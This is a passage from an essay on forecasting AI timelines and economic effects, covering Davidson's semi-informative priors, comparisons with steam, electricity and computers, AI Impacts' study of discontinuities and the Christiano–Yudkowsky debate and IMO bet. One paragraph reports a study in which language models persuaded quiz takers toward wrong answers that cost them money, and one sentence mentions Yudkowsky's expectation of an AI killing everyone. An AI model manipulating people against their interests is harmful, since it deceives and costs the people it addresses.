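| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested $p$ | His view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
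| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | About ten candidates, of which he expected less than half of one to arrive per decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
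| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two past cases, with more weight on years of fast technological progress | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Records of how long they stayed open | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He combined them by judgment into a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

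The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The class Davidson found most relevant contains only successes. Taken at face value, a median of 75 years implies a $p$ of about 1/76, because in this model the chance of success reaches 50% after $1/p-1$ years. He used values of $p$ as low as 1/300, partly to allow for fields that never reached their goal. He had no count of those fields, like the one Kahneman's colleague could recall of curriculum teams that had given up, and suggested compiling one as future work.

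### What counts as a trial

Counting calendar years treats a year in which a handful of people worked on AI as equal to one in which many thousands did. So Davidson also counted research, with each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as one trial. He based this unit on a standard economic model of research,

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L A^{\phi},\qquad \phi<1,$$

where $A$ is the level of AI technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant. In this model, each 1% increase in total research raises $A$ by the same percentage. He then assumed that each such improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

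The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the American research workforce. Davidson set the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% would get the same forecast as before. At 11%, about two and a half times as many trials fit into a year, so the 64 past years count as roughly 159 trials and the next 16 as roughly 40. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to $40/498$, or 8%.

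Measuring research in percentage increases matters as much as the choice to count research. If each researcher-year is a trial, and we start from Laplace's $p=1/2$, the chance by 2036 is 71%. Davidson rejected that unit because, if research grew exponentially, a forecaster would be as optimistic about the next year after a thousand years of failure as at the start.

His last unit is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. To use it, he had to convert research into computing power. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. He also had to forecast the price of computing and how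 much developers would spend. The result was a probability of about 10% that general AI would arrive by 2036. Averaging in estimates based on the computing done by a human brain and by evolution raised it to 15%.

The same 64 years without AGI therefore give 4%, 8% or 15%, depending on whether the chance of AGI is tied to time, research or computing power. That choice is a linking assumption that his four reference classes don't supply, so forecasters have to base it on a belief about what causes progress in AI. The forecasts of inputs can also be wrong. His cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

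Even choosing the starting year requires a judgment about causes. If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, and every year counts equally, the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2%, almost regardless of $p$. But a year in the Bronze Age was far less likely to produce AGI than a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials, and the probability for $p=1/300$ rose to about 3%.

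### The combined forecast

For his overall estimate, Davidson mixed the three units and kept some probability for AGI being impossible. He set the starting weights by intuition.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
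| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high estimate also puts most of its weight on later start dates, which leaves fewer failures to update on. The figures for 2100 assume that spending on computing stops rising after 2036 and that growth in research slows.

The weights then change with the evidence. A version that strongly expected AGI before 2020 should lose weight when it doesn't arrive. A more optimistic assumption can therefore lower the forecast. Suppose each trial is a calendar year and the initial chance that AGI is impossible is 20%. Raising $p$ from 1/50 to 1/10 then lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%. At the higher $p$, AGI would probably have arrived already if it were possible, so 64 years without it raise the probability of impossibility from 20% to 67%.

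### Objections and replies

The reviewers included Hanson, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Reviewers proposed other reference classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. A forecaster who put AGI among the ancient ambitions would presumably choose a much lower $p$. This is the reference class problem again, and Davidson accepted that his choice of class was subjective.

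Davidson also considered whether the method would assign too high a probability to finding the philosopher's stone. He replied that for such a goal a forecaster should use a lower $p$, an earlier start and more weight on impossibility, because no serious scientific field is pursuing it and experts don't think it feasible. That is a fair answer, but it means that distinguishing AGI from alchemy depends largely on expert opinion about what is possible.

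Another objection is that research doesn't consist of independent trials with a constant chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, since each year's work builds on earlier work. Davidson gave three replies:

- A forecaster can start the count later, once success has become possible.
- AGI can be modelled as several separate breakthroughs. If the chance of success in the first 100 years stays fixed, requiring two breakthroughs raises the 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raises it to 6.9%, because probability moves from the early years to later ones.
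- The trials are only a convenient way to produce a curve of probability over time. He thought any other reasonable curve would change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he admitted that his argument for this was not watertight.

The second reply works only if the forecaster doesn't know how many breakthroughs remain. Suppose we knew that general AI needed exactly three more, that they were independent, and that each had the 20% chance by 2036 that Laplace's rule gives. The chance of all three by then would be $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Davidson deliberately left out this kind of knowledge, but a little of it could change the forecast more than all four reference classes do.

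A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual explanation of the method, went further and called the prior "useless", arguing that there is no clear-cut first trial, so it makes no sense to give it a probability. I think this criticism of the arithmetic is too harsh, because $p$ can also stand for a belief about how long AGI would probably take. For example, a $p$ of 1/300 means an even chance of AGI within 299 years. But it is still very hard to say where that belief should come from.

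### How much it predicts

Unlike Hanson's growth forecasts, this one has both a deadline and a probability. Its outcome is less precise, because people could disagree for years about whether a system does "virtually any cognitive task", and the definition has no rule for settling such disagreements. The method also doesn't predict what AI will be able to do before then, which approaches will work or which jobs will change first. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. With the same $p$ and the same number of failed years, each also gets 4%.

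If AGI hasn't arrived by 2036, the low estimate of 1% will have a log score only about a quarter of a bit better than the high estimate of 18%, which is weak evidence for preferring it. If AGI has arrived, the high estimate will score more than four bits better.

The formula ignores progress that falls short of success, as Fermat's Last Theorem shows. In 1980 the theorem had been open for about 343 years. With $p=1/170$, the formula gives a 3% chance of a proof by 1996, and Andrew Wiles completed one in 1994. This doesn't refute the method, since a 3% chance should come up about once in 33 tries, and I picked a famous conjecture that someone did prove. But the formula counts 1986 only as another year without a proof, although by then Ken Ribet had shown that the theorem would follow from another conjecture, which gave Wiles his route to a proof.

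Davidson suggested a backtest on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, but he didn't carry it out.

If no system meets Davidson's definition by the end of 2026, we can redo the calculation with $n=70$ and $m=10$. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 2.6% for $p=1/300$, 5.6% for $p=1/100$ and 0.9% for $p=1/1000$. For the 16 years to 2042, it is 4.2% for $p=1/300$, the same to one decimal place as the 16-year estimate made in 2020. The calculation counts the six years between the two estimates as six more failures, regardless of what AI systems learned to do in that time.

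Davidson made a similar adjustment to his full mixture and found that assuming no AGI by 2025 would cut his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. He suggested this adjustment for people who thought, from the state of AI in 2021, that AGI was at least five years away. He offered the prior only as a starting point, to combine with evidence it leaves out, such as measured trends in what AI systems can do.

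## The comparison with steam, electricity and computers

Davidson's forecast ends when general AI arrives, so it doesn't cover how long the economy then takes to make use of it. The usual outside view on that delay comes from a small class of inventions that economists call general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, suggested that a few of these technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer, drive whole eras of growth. They define a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use, that has a lot of room to improve, and that makes research in those industries more productive.

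The third property is why forecasters usually expect decades to pass between an invention and a visible rise in productivity. The buyer of an electric motor, for example, still has to work out what sort of factory to build around it.

Economists disagree about what else belongs in the class. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that history might not be long enough to contain all the revolutions on one list, which ran from the waterwheel to lasers and mass production. Like Davidson's main class, this one has the defect of containing only successes. Nuclear power was once expected to make electricity too cheap to meter, but nobody uses it to estimate how long a general-purpose technology takes. The class can therefore suggest how long a successful technology needs, but not how likely a promising one is to succeed.

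### Steam and factory electricity

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam engines and railways together added to the growth of British labour productivity (output per worker). The estimates are 0.01 percentage points a year in 1760–1800, 0.02 in 1800–30, 0.20 in 1830–50, 0.38 in 1850–70 and 0.21 in 1870–1910. Railways accounted for more than two-thirds of the peak figure.

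Crafts put the delay at about 80 years in this working paper but at about 100 in the abstract of the published version (2004). Both figures are defensible, because the peak period ran from 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 would add 57 years.

The delay occurred because steam power was expensive. Until 1830, it supplied no more of Britain's power than water did. Steam power cost a textile mill about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £13 in 1850 and £8 in 1870, as engineers learned to build boilers that could safely hold high pressure. The 80-year delay therefore partly reflects how slowly boilers improved, and there is no obvious reason why another technology should take as long.

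Electricity was faster. Thomas Edison opened his first generating stations in 1881. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) pointed out that in 1899 electric lighting had reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. The motors' share was 11% in 1904, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

Faster productivity growth followed the adoption of electric motors. Economists usually measure this growth by total factor productivity (TFP), the output that a given amount of labour and capital together produces. According to David and Wright, TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

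At first, many owners added electric motors to their existing factories, which were still too useful to scrap, and kept using shafts and belts to carry power to groups of machines. The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts hanging from the ceiling, firms could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

Higher wages also contributed to the American productivity surge. The United States ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50–70% higher after 1920 than ten years before. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. British factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electricity by the end of the 1930s, but TFP in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937. The same technology can evidently produce surges of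 very different sizes.

### What the dynamo implied for computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." People soon called this the Solow paradox. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, replied that it might be too early to see the effect. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes him as saying that an observer in 1900 was as far in time from Edison's inventions as an observer in 1990 was from Intel's first memory chips and microprocessor.

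The factory surge ran from 1919 to 1929, so if the comparison is taken literally, computers should have produced theirs from about 2009 to 2019. The table shows how output per hour in American business changed, using growth accounts that Crafts took from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. The contribution of computing includes software and telecoms equipment.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year | Contribution of computing, percentage points |
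|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 1991–95 | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.79 |

The surge in productivity growth came more than ten years earlier than the dynamo comparison predicted, and computing accounts for all of it. It also ended early. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2017) gives average growth of 2.8% a year for 1995–2004 and 1.3% for 2005–15. The decade in which the comparison places the boom was one of the slowest for productivity growth since the Second World War.

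Pethokoukis writes that the boom of the 1990s made David look prescient. That is fair about the direction, since many economists had doubted that computers would ever do much for productivity, but David had not committed to dates. David (1989) offered the history as guidance on the "appropriate time-frame" for computers. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, narrowed the claim. He thought productivity growth might well recover strongly, but wrote that the comparison with the dynamo could show only that it was too soon for disappointment, not that a surge must come or when. By then the surge was about four years old, and he still described the evidence for it as tentative.

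David's paper also shows how much depends on the measure of diffusion. Electric motors took 25 years to go from 0.5% to 38% of factory power. Computers covered the same range in about 18 years, measured by their share of the services that firms get from all their equipment. David thought this compared the wrong things, because the motors that mattered were those attached to individual machines. The share of these grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and the computers' share by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. With one measure computers spread much faster than electricity, and with the other they spread at the same speed. (He also warned that such a close match was probably a coincidence.)

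He did have one result that needs no analogy. A technology that cuts costs adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. Suppose it lowers unit costs by a fraction $s$ and a share $D$ of production uses it, so that average cost is $1-sD$. If $D$ follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) path with speed $k$, productivity grows at

$$g=\frac{s\,k\,D(1-D)}{1-sD},\qquad\text{which peaks at}\qquad D=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-s}}{s}.$$

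The peak comes at 53% for a saving of 20% and at 59% for a saving of 50%. By David's rough extrapolation, computers were at a little under 38% in 1997, so the boom began slightly before the point where this rule would have put its peak.

After 2005, supporters of the comparison could still extend it. In *Will History Repeat Itself?* (2013), Syverson noted that productivity growth in the electrical era also came in two bursts, in 1915–24 and 1932–40, with a slump between them. He matched the first burst to 1995–2004 and suggested that computers could produce a second. On his alignment, it would have run from 2012 to 2020, but it didn't come. Jovanovic and Rousseau, in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), also saw the falling price of computers as a reason for optimism about growth in the new century, just as the productivity slowdown began.

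Another explanation for a missing surge is that the statistics omit part of what firms produce. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2019) argues that general-purpose technologies require large investments in things like training and reorganising work, which statisticians often don't count. In a firm where 100 workers make 100 units a year, ten might stop production for a year to redesign the work, reducing output to 90. The next year, all 100 work in production and make 108 units. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 20%, although the redesign improved it by 8%. Plotted over time, the dip and recovery look like a J. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* had already presented a model in which productivity grows slowly or even falls before a new technology pays off.

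The mechanism is plausible, but people can use it to explain away almost any disappointing figure unless someone measures the hidden investment. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to measure it, and estimated that American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. That adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual TFP growth after 2004, while growth in output per hour had slowed by 1.5 points. Hidden investment in computing can therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown.

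### AI as a normal technology

The best-known current use of this reference class is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people will adopt AI at the pace of earlier technologies and can stay in control of it. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

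According to a review in Jotwell, "AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing a better model from building products with it, and both from the spread of those products through society. A model can improve in months, while hospitals and law firms need years to learn where they can trust it. One of the essay's examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in a hospital.

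The main prediction, in the slides for a talk by Narayanan, is that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". That prediction has no end date and no measure of what counts as transformative. The slides' forecast for work, that "everything will change yet mostly stay the same", would be hard to score.

Narayanan and Kapoor do make two sharper claims in the essay. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither claim has a deadline, but one clear success for AI at either task would refute the corresponding claim.

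Evidence against the claim about persuasion soon appeared. In May 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues published *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They paid people to answer quiz questions correctly, and had either a language model or a paid human argue for particular answers. The model persuaded more people than the humans did, including when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz takers money. The human persuaders could earn a bonus but had no special training, so Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that the result doesn't refute their prediction. The prediction would have been easier to judge if they had said in advance what training counts.

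*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that the social effects of a powerful technology don't follow from the technology alone. Few observers expected so many people to treat chatbots as companions, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted didn't materialise. The guide says such effects are hard to foresee even three to five years ahead, and even if AI itself stops improving. If so, the comparison with electricity may predict the pace of change but not much about what the changes will be.

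Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone builds a very strong form of general AI, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if it came soon. Their agreement makes the dispute clearer but harder to settle with adoption figures, since both sides expect slow adoption for now.

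Critics mostly object to the choice of reference class. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A LessWrong post of the same title grants that organisations adopt new tools slowly, but also rejects that conclusion. The objection has some force, because steam and AI could both start slowly for different reasons. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, on the EA Forum, adds that people could still work with their brains when machines replaced muscle, and asks what work would be left for people if machines replaced brains too.

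The delay in electrification came largely from human work, because architects and engineers had to redesign one factory after another. AI that could do the equivalent redesign work would remove part of the delay in its own adoption, though a hospital would still need years of experience with a new tool before trusting it. The history of steam, electricity and computers can't show whether AI can do that redesign work, so the forecast also needs evidence about AI itself.

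### Which year, and how much of what

To get a date from the comparison, a forecaster has to decide when AI began. Two obvious choices are 2012, the year of AlexNet's success, and 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table adds the delays of earlier technologies to each of these years. The last row uses a delay of 14 years, which is what AI's delay would be if delays kept shrinking at their average rate so far.

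| Precedent | Delay before the surge | Surge begins, counting from 2012 | Counting from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, 1769 to 1850 | 81 years | 2093 | 2103 |
| Electricity, 1881 to 1919 | 38 years | 2050 | 2060 |
| Computers, 1970 to 1995 | 25 years | 2037 | 2047 |
| Delays keep shrinking | 14 years | 2026 | 2036 |

All eight dates come from the same three cases, and they span 77 years. Starting in 1956, as Davidson did, gives 1981 with the computer's delay and 1994 with electricity's. AI produced no surge in either year, but hardly anyone would count that against the comparison, because people would say that AI had not really begun.

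The measure of diffusion matters as much. One measure is the number of people using a technology. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, by OpenAI's count. Surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that more than half of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

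Firms are well behind in adopting AI. About 18% of American firms used it in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to a Census Bureau survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* both discussed in August 2026. Half of firms will use AI by early 2031 if the increase continues in a straight line, or around the end of 2029 if it follows an S-shaped curve. The starting figure depends on the survey's wording, because until late 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes.

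A firm counts as a user whether it uses AI throughout its work or has one employee who drafts emails with it. David measured electricity's share of the power that drove machines, and the nearest equivalent for AI is probably the share of working time that involves it. Bick and his colleagues put this at 4.1% of hours in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. A straight line through those figures reaches 50% in about 2046, and an S-shaped curve reaches it in 2031.

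*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of several steps, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. The comparison with electricity would lead us to expect this, because it suggests a delay between adopting a technology and profiting from it. We would expect the same result if AI agents were not very useful, so the figure does little to tell the two explanations apart until the delay should have ended.

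A testable prediction is still possible. For example, someone who trusts the precedents of electricity and computers could predict, with 85% probability, that American output per hour will not grow by more than 3% a year on average over any five calendar years from 2026 to 2035. Growth averaged 2.8% in the boom of 1995–2004, and the dates implied by those two precedents all fall after 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor have not made this prediction, and the 85% is only an illustration.

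### Counting tasks instead

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached a number without any historical precedent in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a standard result that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises TFP by the size of the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. He then needed three figures:

- about 19.9% of work consists of tasks that AI could affect, according to earlier researchers who had rated tasks one by one;
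- about 23% of those tasks would be worth handing to AI within ten years, a figure he borrowed from a study of computer vision;
- AI would save about 27% of labour costs on each task, the average from two experiments with writers and customer-service workers, which comes to about 14.4% of total costs.

The result is

$$0.199\times0.23\times0.144\approx0.0066,$$

or a rise in TFP of about 0.7% over ten years. He thought even this was probably too high, since the experiments had used tasks that are easy to learn.

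Each step can be checked separately, which is an advantage over the comparison with dynamos. The gain rises to 1.4% if firms hand half of the exposed tasks to AI instead of 23%, and to 2.9% if they hand over all of them. But the figures are based on the AI of 2023 and early 2024, and better systems can do more tasks and save more on each. The calculation also leaves out new products and any help that AI gives to research.

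The forecast has a measure and a deadline, but it would be very hard to confirm. Acemoglu predicts a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year, while TFP growth often changes by more than a percentage point between years. A large, lasting acceleration that economists could trace to AI would refute the forecast. If growth stays ordinary, nobody will be able to distinguish his predicted 0.7% gain from no gain or a 2% gain.

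Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel tried both methods in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). Using Acemoglu's formula with other published values for its inputs, they estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 0.68, about ten times his figure. They got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year over the next decade from the earlier surges with electricity and computers, but had to assume that AI's surge would start almost at once. If they had instead used the 38 years that American factories took, they would have predicted almost no extra growth before 2050.

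## How often technologies jump, and the bet on the mathematics olympiad

The dates of steam, electricity and computers show how long people took to use each invention, but not whether a technology itself improves gradually or in sudden leaps. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, looked for such leaps in the historical record. Several people spent at least four years on the project, which led to *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019).

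### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that raises some measure of progress well above what we would expect from its past trend. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. If a speed record normally rises by 2 km/h a year and one new machine raises it by 30 km/h, that is a jump of 15 years.

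Two of the largest cases come from physics. The Hiroshima bomb released about 3,400 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, while the best chemical explosives released less than twice as much. Explosives had improved so slowly before then that the researchers counted the jump as around 7,000 years of progress. The other case is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose from 4 degrees above absolute zero in 1911 to 23 in 1973, about 35 in 1986 and 93 in 1987. The researchers counted the last step as 140 years of progress.

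Both figures depend on judgment. A straight line from 1911 to the start of 1986 rises by a quarter of a degree a year, which would make the last step worth about 230 years instead of 140. The atomic bomb was a huge jump in energy per kilogram, but the researchers found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

Partway through the project, AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. By 2020 the researchers had examined roughly 40 trends and listed ten events that clearly caused a jump of more than a century's progress, along with another 53 that caused smaller or less certain jumps.

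These counts don't give a base rate directly, because the researchers started largely with technologies where somebody already suspected a jump. Their trends probably contain more jumps than a random set would. They also needed enough earlier data to draw a trend. The method can't measure how sudden the first powered flight was, because there were no earlier flights to compare it with.

To get a rough rate, suppose, for illustration, that each of the 40 trends covers 150 years, for a total of 6,000 years of data. Ten jumps of a century or more would then come to about 1.7% per trend per decade. At that rate, about two of every 100 well-measured trends should jump that far in the next ten years, and probably fewer, given how the researchers chose their cases.

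However, measuring jumps in years treats fast and slow fields very differently. A ten-year jump is a thousandfold improvement for a quantity that doubles every year, but an improvement of less than 1% for one that doubles every thousand years. A very large advance in a fast field such as AI could therefore count as a jump of only a few years.

AI Impacts called the base rate for large jumps "extremely low" and found no convincing reason to expect a higher rate for AI, though it considered the question open.

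### From bridges and bombs to AI

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, relies on this kind of record. In September 2021 he and Yudkowsky argued for several days on a chat server about how abruptly AI would transform the world, which Yudkowsky and Hanson had also disagreed about in 2008.

Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, cars, solar panels and nearly everything else, and he thought Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Christiano reasoned that making something useful generally takes a lot of work, and that more people work on a technology the more valuable it is. People in a crowded field will already have found most of the easy improvements, so big leaps should come mainly in neglected fields, where less is at stake. Carl Shulman, who also took part, compared this to the law of large numbers. When thousands of people contribute ideas, total progress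 is fairly smooth even if each idea is a surprise.

This argument goes beyond a pure outside view, because it explains why jumps are rare and predicts where they should occur. Christiano applied it to the game of Go. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five. After some corrections, his best guess was that AlphaGo Zero was ten years ahead of schedule. He accepted that this was a big jump, but pointed out that few people had worked on Go programs before.

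Yudkowsky distrusted such calculations because someone looking back can usually find a measure that makes an event look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier Go progress dated from 2014. Yudkowsky's main objection was that the history of other technologies had little to do with the question. He imagined Christiano at the dawn of humanity, checking how often earlier adaptations had helped an animal in many environments at once. Human intelligence would have developed whatever the answer was. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, compared using a general base rate here to standing in a bookshop and worrying that it might not have your book because most shops don't sell books.

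Yudkowsky also mentioned the Wright brothers. He doubted that anyone could have predicted from a grand trend in travel that their machine would fly when earlier ones hadn't. Ajeya Cotra, another participant, answered that Christiano's view allows for this, because the first flight did very little for travel. Many people were trying to improve something like the cost per mile, and that took decades of further work.

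Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, suggested a compromise. If one technology in 20 had made a sudden leap, he would start with a 5% chance that AI would do the same. He would change that figure only if he learned something that set AI apart, as entirely new physics set the atomic bomb apart. He knew of nothing comparable about AI. Bensinger thought there was an obvious candidate, since human intelligence had already taken over the world once. They agreed that details about a technology can override a base rate, but disagreed about which details are enough.

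### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano had made his view testable in a 2018 essay by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to double the economy in a year, someone will have built a slightly worse one, which should already speed up growth a great deal.

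Yudkowsky rejected the last step, arguing that a system with 95% of the necessary ideas might not have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano had replied to this example in the essay, saying that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas engineers will try to make every version of an AI useful. Yudkowsky answered that usefulness also depends on the world around the machine, because a car that drives itself in 99% of situations is worth almost nothing if nobody is allowed to put it on the road.

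He expected ordinary growth of around 5% a year to continue until an AI killed everyone within seconds. If that happened, Christiano's test would fail, but no one would survive to observe it.

The test has other weaknesses. It specifies an order of events but no date, so it can't fail until growth becomes extraordinarily fast. It also separates gradual from sudden change less cleanly than it seems to. In the scenario from Hanson's 2004 essay, output first doubles within a single year in 2045. If we assume growth of 7% for 2041 and use his figures for the next three years, output grows by

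$$1.07\times1.08\times1.14\times1.50-1\approx 98\%$$

in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Christiano's prediction would just fail, although in Hanson's scenario the whole economy accelerates over several years and no single AI takes over.

### Looking for something to settle sooner

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept implying that events surprised people like him. He offered to bet on almost anything, including the size of industries, wages, robotics and test scores. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know much about the period before the end. They and the others still considered many possible bets.

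| Possible test | Why it didn't work |
|---|---|
| World output doubles in four years | Too late, and Yudkowsky could hardly win while anyone was there to pay him |
| Someone spends $10 trillion on training one model, or fairly ordinary programmers earn $10 million a year | Yudkowsky thought these fitted Christiano's view better, but Christiano didn't expect them in time to settle anything |
| AI beats the trend on a standard test | Both would start by extending the trend |
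| A machine proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, before AI drives world growth to 7% a year | Christiano gave this a probability of 1/3, but later said such a proof would not surprise him much |
| A small team matches the best translation system with a tenth of the computing power | Developers rarely publish the figures needed to check |

The translation test came closest to their disagreement. Christiano said such a result would be significant evidence against his view if it came the next year, because translation was already a crowded field. But he had been surprised to learn that the paper introducing the transformer reported gains on translation equivalent to using roughly 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He conceded that this was evidence against his view but expected smaller gains in future, while Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size. They did not settle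 which fields were crowded enough to count or how to make the comparison.

Both men also thought their own view fitted the present world well. If asked to forecast a number for the next three years, each would look at the recent trend or at what good forecasters said, and their answers would be close. Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upward but couldn't say which, and he admitted that in 2015 he could not have picked out Go as one of them.

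### Gold by 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school pupils have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. The IMO Grand Challenge invited researchers to build an AI that could win a gold medal. In a further exchange in November 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised if an AI did so in 2024. A reader pointed out that the probability on a public forecasting site was about 8% by 2025, and Yudkowsky said that his own was at least 16%.

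Christiano started at 4%, based on his memories of the 2008 contest. He then looked through the 2011 to 2020 papers and imagined how a very impressive theorem-proving program would have done. Gold seemed unlikely in four of those years, hard but possible in another four, and plausible in two, partly because some years required solving only four problems. An AI would also get several attempts, so he raised his estimate to 8%.

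Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms in February 2022. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. They bet no money, only their credibility as forecasters.

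Yudkowsky and Christiano dropped the Grand Challenge's requirement that developers release their AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's terms required an AI built before the contest. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders later argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, since it might have seen the solutions in training. Christiano answered that by then he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

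The hardest problem was even more difficult to define. Christiano chose problem 6, unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). In those cases he chose problem 3. Commenters warned that problems that are hard for people can be easy for machines. One, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought that a program with specialised solvers might have scored 35 points out of 42 in 2015 without coming close to solving problem 6.

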